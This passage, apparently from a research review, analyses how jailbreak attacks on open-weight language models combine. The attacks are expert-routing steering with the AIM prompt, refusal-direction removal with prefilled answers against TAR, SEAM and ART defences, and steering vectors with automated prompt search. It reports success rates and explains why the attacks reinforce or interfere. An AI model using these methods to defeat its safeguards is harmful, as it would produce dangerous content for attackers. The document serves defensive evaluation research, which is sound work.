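A third set of results covers all six models but has only two of the four arms. It uses 60 requests from StrongREJECT, another standard set, all with the AIM prompt. Adding unsafe steering lowered the safe rate from 100% to 0% on GPT-OSS-120B, from 100% to 40% on GPT-OSS-20B, from 93% to 12% on Phi-3.5-MoE and from 97% to 47% on OLMoE. Mixtral and Qwen3, which AIM had already jailbroken, fell by four and two points. The drop on GPT-OSS-20B is the most striking, because steering alone had almost no effect on that model with any of the direct requests.

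The paper also includes a control with randomly chosen experts, but it is unclear whether the control used the AIM prompt. GPT-OSS-120B stayed 100% safe on 50 AdvBench requests when Fayyaz and colleagues altered as many random experts as SteerMoE does. In the same comparison, safety was 0% with SteerMoE's own selection, whereas in the main results it was 90% with routing alone and 0% only with routing and AIM together. Every row of the control therefore probably included AIM. If so, the control shows that the joint effect depends on which experts are changed; otherwise, the two sets of results contradict each other.

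### Are the two attacks "orthogonal"?

Fayyaz and colleagues describe their intervention as "orthogonal" to existing jailbreak methods. This is right if "orthogonal" means that the intervention can be combined with those methods, since they combined it with two prompt attacks on four models without difficulty.

In the statistical sense, the word is wrong for most of the table. Independent attacks on GPT-OSS-120B would have left 90% of answers safe. A reader who took the word to mean statistical independence would underestimate the result, expecting the combination to reduce safety only slightly more than routing alone.

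It is harder to say whether the attacks are mechanistically distinct. The paper's explanation is that a prompt may fail to defeat the safeguards by itself, and that small changes in routing can then "tip the balance". On this account, both attacks act on one shared quantity, as in the shared-margin model, which doesn't fit well with their having separate mechanisms.

The MultiJail figures do not fit well with the simplest version of that model, in which the margins are normally distributed and the shifts are fixed. AIM would have to lower the margins so much that adding routing produced harmful answers to 93% of the Thai requests, yet leave all 315 safe when used alone. This is possible only if the margins start very high, but two of the Thai requests got harmful answers with no attack, which limits how high the margins can be. Even with a generous allowance for sampling error, the model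 predicts that the combination would succeed on fewer than half of the requests.

This argument rests on two answers and fails if the judge mislabelled them. Alternatively, AIM may have two opposite effects. It is an old and widely published template, so developers may have trained models to refuse any prompt that uses it. It could then trigger a refusal while the model's refusal mechanism works, and encourage a harmful answer once routing has disabled that mechanism. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain how a prompt that achieves nothing alone can be so effective in combination.

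Liang and colleagues also found direct evidence that prompt attacks themselves change routing. They compared jailbreak prompts that had worked on OLMoE with plain versions of the same requests that the model had refused, and looked for experts that ran more often under the jailbreaks. The experts they found for different prompt attacks overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance. A routing intervention therefore acts on a part of the model that the prompt has already changed, though it may not act on the same experts. The experts Liang and colleagues selected were nearly all in the first few layers, while SteerMoE's were concentrated in the middle layers.

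### The judge, fluency and the choice of settings

A safe rate of 0% means that Llama Guard 3 labelled every answer unsafe, not that every answer would have helped someone do harm. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) compared this classifier with two human annotators on answers from two other mixture-of-experts models, and found that the classifier counted 89% to 97% of partial answers as harmful. On one of the models, a change in routing raised the share of harmful answers by 18.4 points according to the classifier, but by 13.6 points when the annotators counted only clearly harmful ones. The same classifier scored every arm of the SteerMoE test, so a strict threshold alone can't produce a gap between 90% and 0%. But a model playing a villain may write a lot that sounds unsafe but contains little of use, which would inflate the AIM results in particular.

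Fayyaz and colleagues checked that steering left the models fluent. A second language model rated the writing and gave the unsafely steered models between 96% and 100% of the maximum score. It rated only answers to harmless prompts, so nobody measured the fluency of the answers that the combined attack produced. This matters because *RouteHijack* (2026), which includes SteerMoE among its baselines, reports that direct manipulation of routing frequently reduced output to gibberish. Pure gibberish would probably count as safe, which would make the attack look weaker. Broken text with recognisable harmful fragments is more of a concern because a classifier might mark it unsafe.

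Another weakness is how the steering strength was chosen. Fayyaz and colleagues chose the number of experts to alter separately for each model. They recommend a search that weighs the effect on behaviour against fluency, but do not describe a separate set of requests for it. Choosing settings on the test requests would inflate the results for both arms that involve routing. By contrast, te Lintelo and colleagues tuned their method on one set of conversations and reported results on another. Tuning can hardly explain the GPT-OSS-120B result, which held across AdvBench, StrongREJECT and three languages, but it could matter for the smaller effects, such as OLMoE with FFA.

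The comparison with other single attacks is less reliable than the combined results. The paper includes GCG, which automatically searches for a string of characters to append to a request, and all four models stayed at least 98% safe against it. But the strings were optimised for Llama-2, a different and older model, so the result shows that they transfer badly and gives little evidence of how the four models would fare against strings made for them. ArtPrompt, which hides words in ASCII art, was the most effective single attack on GPT-OSS-120B and Phi-3.5-MoE, with safe rates of 58% and 40%. The paper reports no combination of ArtPrompt with routing.

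### Running fewer experts

The closest later experiment changed routing to make models faster rather than to attack them. Companies that serve mixture-of-experts models can speed them up by dropping, for each token, the selected experts to which the router gives the least weight. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether this weakens refusal. They ran 472 harmful requests with and without the speed-up, and with and without a published jailbreak template that tells the model not to refuse, which gives all four arms. Llama Guard 3 again judged the responses. With about a quarter of the selected experts dropped, the safe response rates on three models related to those in the SteerMoE test were as follows. The last column is again calculated with the independence formula.

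| Model | No attack | Template alone | Fewer experts alone | Both | Independence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 96.6% | 75.8% | 97.2% | 66.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.7% | 90.0% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.3% | 93.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

On OLMoE, running fewer experts had no effect on plain requests but made the template clearly more effective. The combined safe rate is about seven percentage points below the sum-bound minimum of 73.0%. The test used greedy decoding, so the bound applies almost directly, and roughly 7% of requests or more produced unsafe responses only with both changes. Nobody had selected these experts for their connection with safety, so a joint effect between routing and prompts can arise by accident when an operator changes a setting to save money.

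GPT-OSS-20B matches the independence prediction exactly, although SteerMoE with AIM had cut its safe rate from 100% to 40%. The two experiments used different prompts and different routing changes, so either could explain the difference, but it fits the idea that the choice of experts is what matters on the GPT-OSS models. Qwen3 became safer with fewer experts, and is again the model on which changing the routing did not make the prompt more effective.

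The largest effect was on Qwen1.5-MoE, which the SteerMoE test did not include. Its safe rate stayed at 92.4% on plain requests but fell from 53.4% to 35.0% under the template. Of the 101 answers that turned harmful, 92 differed from the original answer at the first token. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tried restoring the full set of experts for the prompt and first token, and running fewer for the rest of the answer. This removed almost all of the increase in harmful answers, both on this model and on OLMoE.

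## Refusal-direction removal combined with prefilled answers

Prefilling lets an attacker set an answer's opening tokens, which is where most of the answers that turned harmful with fewer experts first diverged. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested models with no attack, with prefilling alone, with the refusal direction removed, and with both attacks together. Most of the models had been hardened against harmful fine-tuning. On a hardened model with three billion parameters (3B), the combined attack succeeded on 80% of requests, compared with the 51% expected if the two attacks acted independently. On an unhardened 8B model, the combined result matched the rate expected under independence. In several other tests, adding the prefilled opening made direction removal less effective.

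### What TAR and SEAM resist

The two hardening methods, TAR and SEAM, are meant to stop someone from fine-tuning a model on harmful examples until it no longer refuses.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer simulates a fine-tuning attack on the model, measures how harmful the attacked copy is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. In simplified form, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

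$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term in TAR's training objective averages the harm over many simulated attacks, and the second keeps the model useful for ordinary work. TAR did best at hiding knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, a Llama-3 8B protected with TAR answered 35.2% of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. Guessing would score 25%. The version that protects refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against it and 72.5% of the time against a model with ordinary refusal training. Kuo and colleagues tested a refusal version.

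SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, makes harmful fine-tuning wreck the model. Fine-tuning moves the weights a small step $\eta$ against the gradient $g_a$ of the loss on harmful examples. If $g_b$ is the gradient of the loss on harmless ones, that step changes the harmless loss as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta - \eta\, g_a) \approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_a^\top g_b$$

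SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposite directions. The product $g_a^\top g_b$ is then negative, so training the model toward harmful answers makes it worse at other tasks. In one test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on kinds of harm that SEAM's training had not covered. The strongest attack raised the unprotected model's harmfulness score to 77.5% and left its average on general benchmarks at 48.9%. The protected model scored 0% for harmfulness, and its benchmark average fell from 50.9% to 26.6%.

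TAR and SEAM both work by changing what happens when an attacker updates the weights by gradient descent. Prefilling leaves the weights unchanged, and direction removal edits them with a projection calculated from average activations, so neither attack takes the gradient steps that TAR simulates or that trigger SEAM's collapse. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that they considered only fine-tuning attackers, not jailbreaks through the input, and Wang and colleagues defined their attacker as someone who fine-tunes on harmful examples. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same gap in protection against other attacks in a separate evaluation, which included a Llama 1B model with a self-destructive safeguard. Prefilling with a malicious system prompt and removing the refusal direction each substantially raised that model's rate of harmful answers.

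Kuo and colleagues trained their own copies of both defences, and these copies may be weaker than the originals. When training TAR, for example, they simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, while Tamirisa and colleagues used 64.

### Results by model size and defence

The main comparison uses Llama models of three sizes and requests from BeaverTails. HarmBench's classifier is the judge, and the prefilled opening is the same generic phrase for every request. The table gives attack success rates. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

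| Model | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Removal | Both | Independence prediction | Shared-margin prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None | 15% | 30% | 68% | 80% | 74% | 84% |
| 3B | None | 16% | 37% | 59% | 89% | 69% | 81% |
| 8B | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% | 86% | 91% |
| 1B | SEAM | 5% | 14% | 38% | 61% | 44% | 60% |
| 3B | SEAM | 3% | 20% | 41% | 80% | 51% | 79% |
| 8B | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% | 74% | 87% |
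| 1B | TAR | 4% | 3% | 16% | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| 3B | TAR | 6% | 3% | 22% | 13% | 20% | 14% |
| 8B | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% | 29% | 37% |

The two attacks reinforced each other most clearly on the 3B models. On the 3B SEAM model, the combined rate of 80% is also well above the 61% sum of the single rates. Even if each arm had only 100 requests, the 95% interval for that excess would run from about 4 to 34 points. On the 1B SEAM model, the combined rate also exceeds the sum, 61% against 52%, but with 100 requests per arm the excess could be due to chance. On the unhardened 3B model, the single rates add up to 96%, so the combined rate could exceed the sum by at most 4 points, and the comparison has almost no power.

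The 8B results fit both independence and complete overlap almost exactly. If prefilling worked only on requests where removal already worked, the combined rates would be 85%, 73% and 26%, each within two percentage points of what Kuo and colleagues measured. Prefilling was too weak on these models for the test to distinguish an independent second attack from a redundant one.

The last column applies the shared-margin model. Let $\Phi^{-1}$ convert a success rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Each attack shifts that position by a fixed amount, and the shifts add:

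$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{AB}) = \Phi^{-1}(p_A) + \Phi^{-1}(p_B) - \Phi^{-1}(p_0)$$

For the 3B SEAM model, the positions are −1.88 with no attack, −0.84 with prefilling and −0.23 with removal. The combination should be at −0.84 − 0.23 + 1.88 = 0.81, which corresponds to a success rate of 79%. The observed rate was 80%.

This model's predictions are within eight points of the measured success rate on all six smaller language models, whereas the independence prediction is off by as much as 29. It also accounts for the drop on the small TAR models. Prefilling alone made those slightly safer, so the model predicts that adding it to removal will make them safer too. On the 8B models, it overestimates success every time, by 14 points with SEAM. The good fit on the smaller models doesn't prove that there is a single mechanism.

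The prefilling results may understate how effective prefilling can be. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that a short affirmative opening cut refusals of AdvBench requests from 100% to 3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and that 94% of the non-refusals contained coherent harmful content. Kuo and colleagues found no gain from prefilling on an unhardened Qwen model of similar size, with success falling from 30% to 27%. The two studies used different requests, openings and scoring methods, any of which could explain the gap. A stronger opening might change the 8B results in particular.

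*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, the study's conference version, concludes that the defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". Shallow alignment usually means that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Prefilling tests this directly, and it raised success against the 8B SEAM model by only four points. This weak result also complicates the paper's conclusion.

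### Where the second attack made things worse

Kuo and colleagues also ran the 8B models on AdvBench and HarmBench. For TAR, the paper's tables give two different success rates for removal alone, so the table below shows both, with the independence prediction for each.

| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Removal | Both | Independence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
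| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% or 68% | 43% | 66% or 71% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% | 94% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% or 77% | 38% | 31% or 76% |

On AdvBench, removing the refusal direction succeeded against TAR at least 62% of the time, but adding a prefilled opening lowered the success rate to 43%. Prefilling alone raised the success rate, so neither independence nor a shared margin can explain this drop. The two attacks seem to interfere with each other, whichever figure for removal alone is right.

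On HarmBench, the 33% figure implies that the attacks slightly reinforce each other, while the 77% figure implies that they interfere badly. The lower figure is hard to believe, because the paper also reports a 52% success rate from trying just five randomly chosen versions of the removal edit, and the headline figure is supposed to cover 96 versions. But if one cell is wrong or comes from a different run, the cells beside it may have the same problem, so neither TAR row is strong evidence.

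The SEAM rows are more trustworthy, since their removal figures agree throughout the paper. They show smaller drops of eight points on AdvBench and six on HarmBench. When the results on small Qwen and Gemma models are included, adding prefilling to removal lowered the success rate in 7 of 14 tests on hardened models and 1 of 7 on unhardened ones. Some of these drops are probably noise, but prefilling can clearly make direction removal less effective.

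A generic prefilled opening might steer the model into a vaguer answer than it would have written with only the refusal direction removed, and the judge might then mark that answer harmless. An evaluator could check this guess by reading the answers to requests where removal alone succeeded but the combination failed.

### Why size and defence might matter

The size comparison is confounded by differences in training, because the 1B and 3B models belong to Llama 3.2 and the 8B model to Llama 3.1. The explanations below are conjectures that nobody has tested on this pair of attacks.

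On the 8B models, refusal may no longer be why some requests still get safe answers after the refusal direction is removed. The model may already be complying with answers that the judge considers harmless, in which case a prefilled compliant opening can't help. With SEAM, whose training also makes harmful answers less likely, the model may have become worse at writing them. If so, most of the remaining safe answers on the 8B models would contain no refusal, which an evaluator could check by counting the refusals.

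Alternatively, the two attacks may overlap more on larger models. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked internal signals of refusal and harmfulness over the course of prefilled openings in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. By the end of the opening, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen for a harmless request, while the harmfulness signal was still detectable. If removal has already deleted the refusal signal, there is little of it left for prefilling to weaken.

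Kwon's experiments, mainly on models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, suggest that prefilling also works in a way that would not overlap with removal. Kwon gave a model with no safety training the same kind of opening and blocked the early part of the answer from attending to it. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when an equal amount of attention was blocked elsewhere. Part of the effect therefore comes from a language model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it is given. Small models might depend on that tendency more, but neither study compared model sizes to test this or combined prefilling with removal.

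The SEAM defence trains a model to reproduce refusals, and the model might still open with an apology after the refusal direction is removed. Prefilling would skip that apology. The smaller SEAM models would then have two separate checks, and each attack would disable one of them. In the simpler shared-margin account, SEAM raises the margin enough that either attack alone usually falls short, but the two together overcome it.

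Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR is more resistant because the model keeps a clearer internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They plotted the models' internal states in two dimensions after removing the refusal direction, and the two kinds of request lay further apart with TAR than with SEAM or no defence. This is weak evidence, because the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two. The plot also doesn't explain why prefilling would be counterproductive.

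### One success in 96 tries

All the removal rates above are generous because they count a request as answered if any version of the edit produced a harmful answer. Kuo and colleagues tried 48 versions on each 1B model, 84 on each 3B model and 96 on each 8B model. No single edited model achieved the 73% reported for the 8B SEAM model on BeaverTails. A version chosen at random succeeded on 4% of requests, compared with 2% with no attack, while the version that did best on a separate set of requests succeeded on 58%. Against TAR, the version chosen by the same method succeeded on only 6%, compared with 26% for the full search. SEAM therefore has one serious weakness that an attacker can find once and reuse, whereas the successes against TAR are spread over many edits that each work on a few requests.

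With 20 random versions at every size, success on BeaverTails was 28% at 1B, 19% at 3B and 39% at 8B, so the larger search doesn't explain why removal worked best on the 8B SEAM model.

The search over edited models weakens the independence test because prefilling alone had only one attempt per request. If the combined arm used the same search as removal alone, it gave prefilling dozens of attempts, each on a slightly different model. If an opening works 5% of the time and the edits only add random variation, twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time. Attempts on near-identical models are much more alike than that, but repetition could still explain some of the reinforcement on the 3B models. A better control would combine the prefilled opening with an equal number of random edits that leave the refusal direction intact. If the combined arm instead used fewer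 versions than removal alone, some of the apparent interference could also be an artefact.

A search that keeps any harmful answer may also select edits that damage the model. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for tampered models, limits how much of a model's ability an attack may destroy. Without that limit, some tampered models scored as harmful on measures of refusal and compliance but had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous.

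The choice of judge affects the measured success rate at least as much as the search does. In a separate comparison with fine-tuning attacks, Kuo and colleagues used a different classifier, and removal succeeded against the 8B TAR model on 83% of BeaverTails requests instead of 26%. TAR's apparent robustness may therefore come largely from how the main judge scores its answers.

The figures for the 1B SEAM model also vary within the paper. Removal alone succeeds on 23%, 38% or 43% of requests, depending on the table, and the combination on 61% or 75%. The combined rate exceeds the sum of the single rates whichever figures are used, so there is still evidence of a joint effect, but its size is uncertain.

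### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's strategy to direction removal. During training, the developer removes the refusal direction from each layer in turn and finds the layer where this most increases the probability of harmful answers. The developer then changes the original weights so that the edited copy becomes worse at producing those answers. With $\tilde\theta$ for the edited weights, $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ for the loss on harmful answers and $\ell_{\text{benign}}$ for the loss on benign examples, the objective to minimise is roughly

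$$-\gamma_1 \log\big(\ell_{\text{harm}}(\tilde\theta) + \varepsilon\big) + \gamma_2\,\ell_{\text{benign}}(\theta).$$

The first term falls as harmful answers become less likely in the edited copy. The logarithm reduces the reward for raising a loss that is already high, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. As a shortcut, the developer calculates the gradient of the first term on the edited copy and applies it directly to the original model.

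Kuo and colleagues added ART to three versions of a 1B Gemma model and repeated the BeaverTails test.

| Existing defence | Removal, without ART | Removal, with ART | Both attacks, without ART | Both attacks, with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 49% | 96% | 67% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 76% | 68% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 66% | 56% |

ART never trains against prefilling, yet it reduced success with prefilling alone to nearly zero in all three cases. In the first row, however, ART lowered success by 44 points against removal alone but by only 29 against both attacks together, which shows why a defence needs a combined test. After ART, adding prefilling to removal still raised success by 18 points, more than the sum bound allows without a joint effect. Before ART, removal alone succeeded so often that a joint effect of this size could not have appeared.

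Hardened models refuse harmless requests more often. The unhardened Llama 1B model wrongly refused 0.5% of ordinary instructions, compared with 2.1% for the SEAM version and 5.4% for the TAR version. Kuo and colleagues left some of the training that SEAM and TAR use out of ART because it significantly increased such refusals, and they describe ART's own loss of usefulness as modest. Stronger protection can increase these refusals further. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), the version of a related defence that stopped both removal and prefilling had an over-refusal score of 49.5%, compared with 20.0% for a version that almost completely stopped prefilling but not removal.

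Even with ART, removing the refusal direction, alone or combined with prefilled answers, succeeded on 49% to 68% of requests. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the models keep from pretraining, and conclude that robust safety will require eliminating it. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) gives that view some support. Models whose only safety measure was refusal training were the most fragile when researchers removed the refusal direction, while those whose pretraining text had also been filtered and rewritten were partly robust.

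## Benign steering vectors combined with automated jailbreak search

In the tests of expert routing and direction removal, one attacker controlled both the prompt and the model's internals. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, a developer steered the model to make it more useful, and an attacker who could only send text then searched for a prompt to jailbreak it. On Llama-2 7B, the search succeeded on 77% of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench without steering, 88.75% with steering toward writing JSON (a structured data format), and 95% with steering toward compliance. As with running fewer experts, an operator can accidentally strengthen a prompt attack, and the attacker doesn't need the weights or need to know about the steering.

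### Two vectors built from harmless data

Developers use compliance steering to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. Xiong and colleagues took 100 ordinary instructions, paired each with a short refusal and a short agreement, and found the main direction in which the model's activations differed between the two. They then steered the model's activations toward agreement on every request. The data contained nothing harmful, but the vector is designed to reduce refusals, so some loss of safety is unsurprising.

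JSON steering is a more interesting test because it has no obvious connection with refusal. Xiong and colleagues compared 400 prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, and scaled the average difference in activations to length one. Call this direction $\hat{u}$. The intervention then sets each activation's component along $\hat{u}$ to $\bar{z}$, the average for prompts that ask for JSON:

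$$x' = x + (\bar{z} - \hat{u}^\top x)\,\hat{u}$$

Direction removal is the same operation with $\bar{z} = 0$.

Both vectors worked as intended. Compliance steering cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% on Gemma 7B, though only from 2% to 0% on Llama-3 8B. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 points on the three models.

Although the data for compliance steering were benign, Xiong and colleagues used harmful questions to help choose the steering strength. They looked for a setting that gave good answers to harmless requests and a low refusal rate on harmful questions. A developer who tuned only on harmless requests might steer less strongly and do less damage.

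### Steering without a prompt attack

Compliance steering alone raised Llama-3 8B's attack success rate on plain HarmBench requests from 2% to 38.5%. The same vector removed only two refusals in 100 harmless requests, which is too small a benefit for a developer to justify that increase.

JSON steering raised Llama-2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, but the increase may have nothing to do with JSON. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction can raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. Testing a random vector of the same size on the same requests would show how much of the 11.5% comes simply from disturbing the network.

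In the conference version, Xiong and colleagues add vectors for truthfulness and reasoning. They also weaken their conclusion from the February 2026 version, saying that benign steering "can erode" the safety margin rather than that it does so systematically.

### Adding automated search

The main search method, CoP, uses a second language model to rewrite a harmful request repeatedly based on the target's replies. The table gives attack success rates for the two cases where the paper reports numbers for all four arms. The last two columns are calculated.

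| Model and steering | No attack | Steering alone | Search alone | Both | Independence prediction | Sum of single rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, JSON | 0% | 11.5% | 77% | 88.75% | 80% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3 8B, compliance | 4% | 36% | 73% | 93% | 82% | 109% |

The Llama-3 row comes from a separate comparison, which is why its first two figures differ slightly from those above.

In both cases the combination succeeded more often than independence predicts, by more than chance would explain. The excess is 9 points for JSON steering, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 14. It is 11 points for compliance steering, where the interval would be about 3 to 19 even if the comparison used only 100 requests. But neither row shows that any request needed both attacks. For JSON steering, the combined rate exceeds the sum of the two separate rates by only one request in 400. On Llama-3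 that sum is above 100%, so the combined rate could not exceed it.

The 95% success rate for Llama-2 with compliance steering is harder to interpret because the paper shows the rate for steering alone only in a chart. If steering and the jailbreak search acted independently, steering alone would have to succeed on about 78% of requests to produce a combined rate of 95%, which would be twice its effect on Llama-3.

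Xiong and colleagues also tried two other search methods, PAIR and TAP, on Llama-2, but the results are inconclusive because they used only 50 requests. PAIR's successes rose from 5 to 10, as discussed earlier, which could be chance. With compliance steering, TAP's successes rose from 10 to 17, a gain of 14 points with a 95% interval of about −3 to 31. With JSON steering, PAIR succeeded on 14% of requests and TAP on 26%. If JSON steering alone succeeds on 11.5% of these requests too, independence predicts 20% for PAIR and 29% for TAP. Both observed rates are below these predictions, which is, if anything, the opposite direction from the large test, but the gaps could also be noise.

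### Why adaptive search differs from a fixed prompt

Unlike a role-play template, which is the same text in every arm of an experiment, an automated search produces different prompts when the model changes. In the combined arm, therefore, the model is steered and the attacker has also adapted to the steered model, so two things differ from the search-only arm. A steered model probably also gives the search better feedback, because a partly helpful answer shows more clearly than a flat refusal which rewordings are promising.

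Search also magnifies small changes in each try's chance of success. Suppose a search makes 20 independent tries, each with probability $q$ of success. If $q$ is 7%, the search succeeds on 77% of requests, which matches the result on the unsteered Llama-2. Raising $q$ to about 10% gives 89%, the result with JSON steering, and raising it to 14% gives 95%, the result with compliance steering. These values of $q$ are not estimates, because real tries are not independent and some requests are much harder than others. But the example shows that steering might add only a few percentage points to each try's chance of success.

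As with the search over edited models, some of the excess over independence could come from repeated tries, because the steering-only arm had only one. An evaluator could check this by sampling responses to the plain request from the steered model as many times as the search does. Replaying the prompts found on the unsteered model against the steered one would separate the effect of steering from the effect of adapting the prompts to the steered model.

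An experiment with fixed prompts avoids both problems. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models to refuse fewer harmless requests, then tested 100 harmful requests alone and with each of 25 published jailbreak prompts. The figures below, for vectors made by subtracting average activations, are the shares of answers that a safety classifier labelled harmful. They are converted from the paper's safety scores, and the last two columns are calculated.

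| Model | No attack | Steering alone | Jailbreak prompts alone | Both | Independence prediction | Sum of single rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3% | 7% | 45% | 73% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 14% | 40% | 56% | 41% | 54% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5% | 13% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 21% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 8% | 4% | 40% | 56% | 37% | 44% |

The combination succeeded more often than independence predicts on all four models. Its success rate also exceeded the sum of the individual rates by 21 points on Llama-3.1 8B and by 12 on Gemma, which is better evidence of a joint effect than anything in the search experiments. The two-point excesses on the other two models could be noise. Repeated tries can't explain these results, because the rates are averages over prompts, not the best result for each request. However, the prompts and requests recur across the 2,500 tests, so they provide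 less information than 2,500 independent tests would.

The Gemma row also shows how a safety check can mislead a developer, because the steered model looked slightly safer than the original on plain harmful requests.

### Interaction in effort rather than final success

Given enough tries, a search succeeds on nearly every request whether or not a second attack helps it. If the second attack raises $q$, the chance of success on each try, from 20% to 35%, the average number of tries needed falls from 5 to about 3, but the success rate after 20 tries rises by only about one point, from 98.8% to almost 100%. An evaluator who recorded only the final rate would conclude that the second attack was almost useless.

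Something similar can happen when both attacks change the prompt. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports a selected pair of framings that together lowered a model's internal refusal score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with the better framing alone, the pair raised first-turn success by 28 points but final success by only 2. Average first-turn gains across ten combinations were much smaller, at 2.5 to 5.6 points over the best control.

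Effort matters in practice because each try costs an attacker money and gives the operator of a hosted model another chance to notice. Someone who runs the weights privately faces only the cost. Recording success after each try, rather than only at the end, would show the difference in effort, and the search already produces those results.

### First tokens and the safety margin

Xiong and colleagues give two connected explanations for their results. Steering makes the model less likely to open with a refusal, and once an answer has begun without one, the model tends to continue it. Steering also makes the model represent harmful requests internally as more like harmless ones, which reduces the safety margin.

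To test the first idea, they took 125 harmful answers written by another model and fed them to the steered and unsteered versions of Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B. At each token they measured how far the two versions' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token $w$. The divergence was largest over the first few tokens and then fell quickly.

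This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The divergence measures the size of a change, not its direction, so a spike could reflect a switch from one style of refusal to another. However, in the paper's sample answers, steered models open with agreement or JSON where the original models refused. The later fall in divergence is partly due to the test's design, because both versions read the same harmful text, which acts like a prefilled answer and makes even the unsteered model likely to continue it. A stronger test would switch steering off for the first few tokens and check whether the harmful answers disappear, much as Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did when they restored the full set of experts for the prompt and first token.

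The argument about the margin starts from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model judges harmfulness by a score $w^\top x$, where $x$ is the activation and $w$ is a fixed direction. Adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the score to

$$w^\top (x + \alpha v) = w^\top x + \alpha\, w^\top v.$$

If $w^\top v$ is negative, the harmfulness score of every request falls by the same amount. A jailbreak prompt that lowers the score a little further could then be enough to make the model comply, as in the shared-margin model. Xiong and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests at every layer of Llama-3 8B.

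Xiong and colleagues' evidence that steering lowers the score is much weaker. It comes from another two-dimensional plot, made with t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours together. They drew a line between harmful and harmless requests in the plot, and 60.8% of harmful requests crossed it after compliance steering and 58.2% after JSON steering. But t-SNE does not preserve distances between groups, and the line does not correspond to any boundary that the model uses. They call the plot qualitative and the line illustrative.

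The plot also compares steered harmful requests with unsteered harmless ones, although steering moves harmless requests too. Nor do the percentages of requests crossing the line track refusal rates. On another set of harmful requests, compliance steering cut the same model's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, while JSON steering cut it only from 86% to 83%. If crossing the line meant that the model had stopped detecting harm, two vectors with nearly equal crossing rates should reduce refusals by similar amounts. Applying the linear classifier to the steered activations would test the idea without first reducing their dimensions.

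### Overlap with the refusal direction

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, March 2026) gives better evidence because it compares many vectors. The team built vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy and self-awareness, and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They tested 100 harmful requests on their own and with two simple jailbreak templates. Steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points on the plain requests, but often by more than 30 with the templates. Across all the tests, the changes ranged from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise.

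A vector's meaning predicted its effect poorly. Steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made models refuse more, while steering toward self-awareness made them comply more. Li and colleagues found a much better predictor in the cosine similarity between each vector and the model's refusal direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised attack success, and vectors that pointed along it lowered success. With one of the templates, cosine similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation among the nine vectors on five of the models, but 2% on the smallest model.

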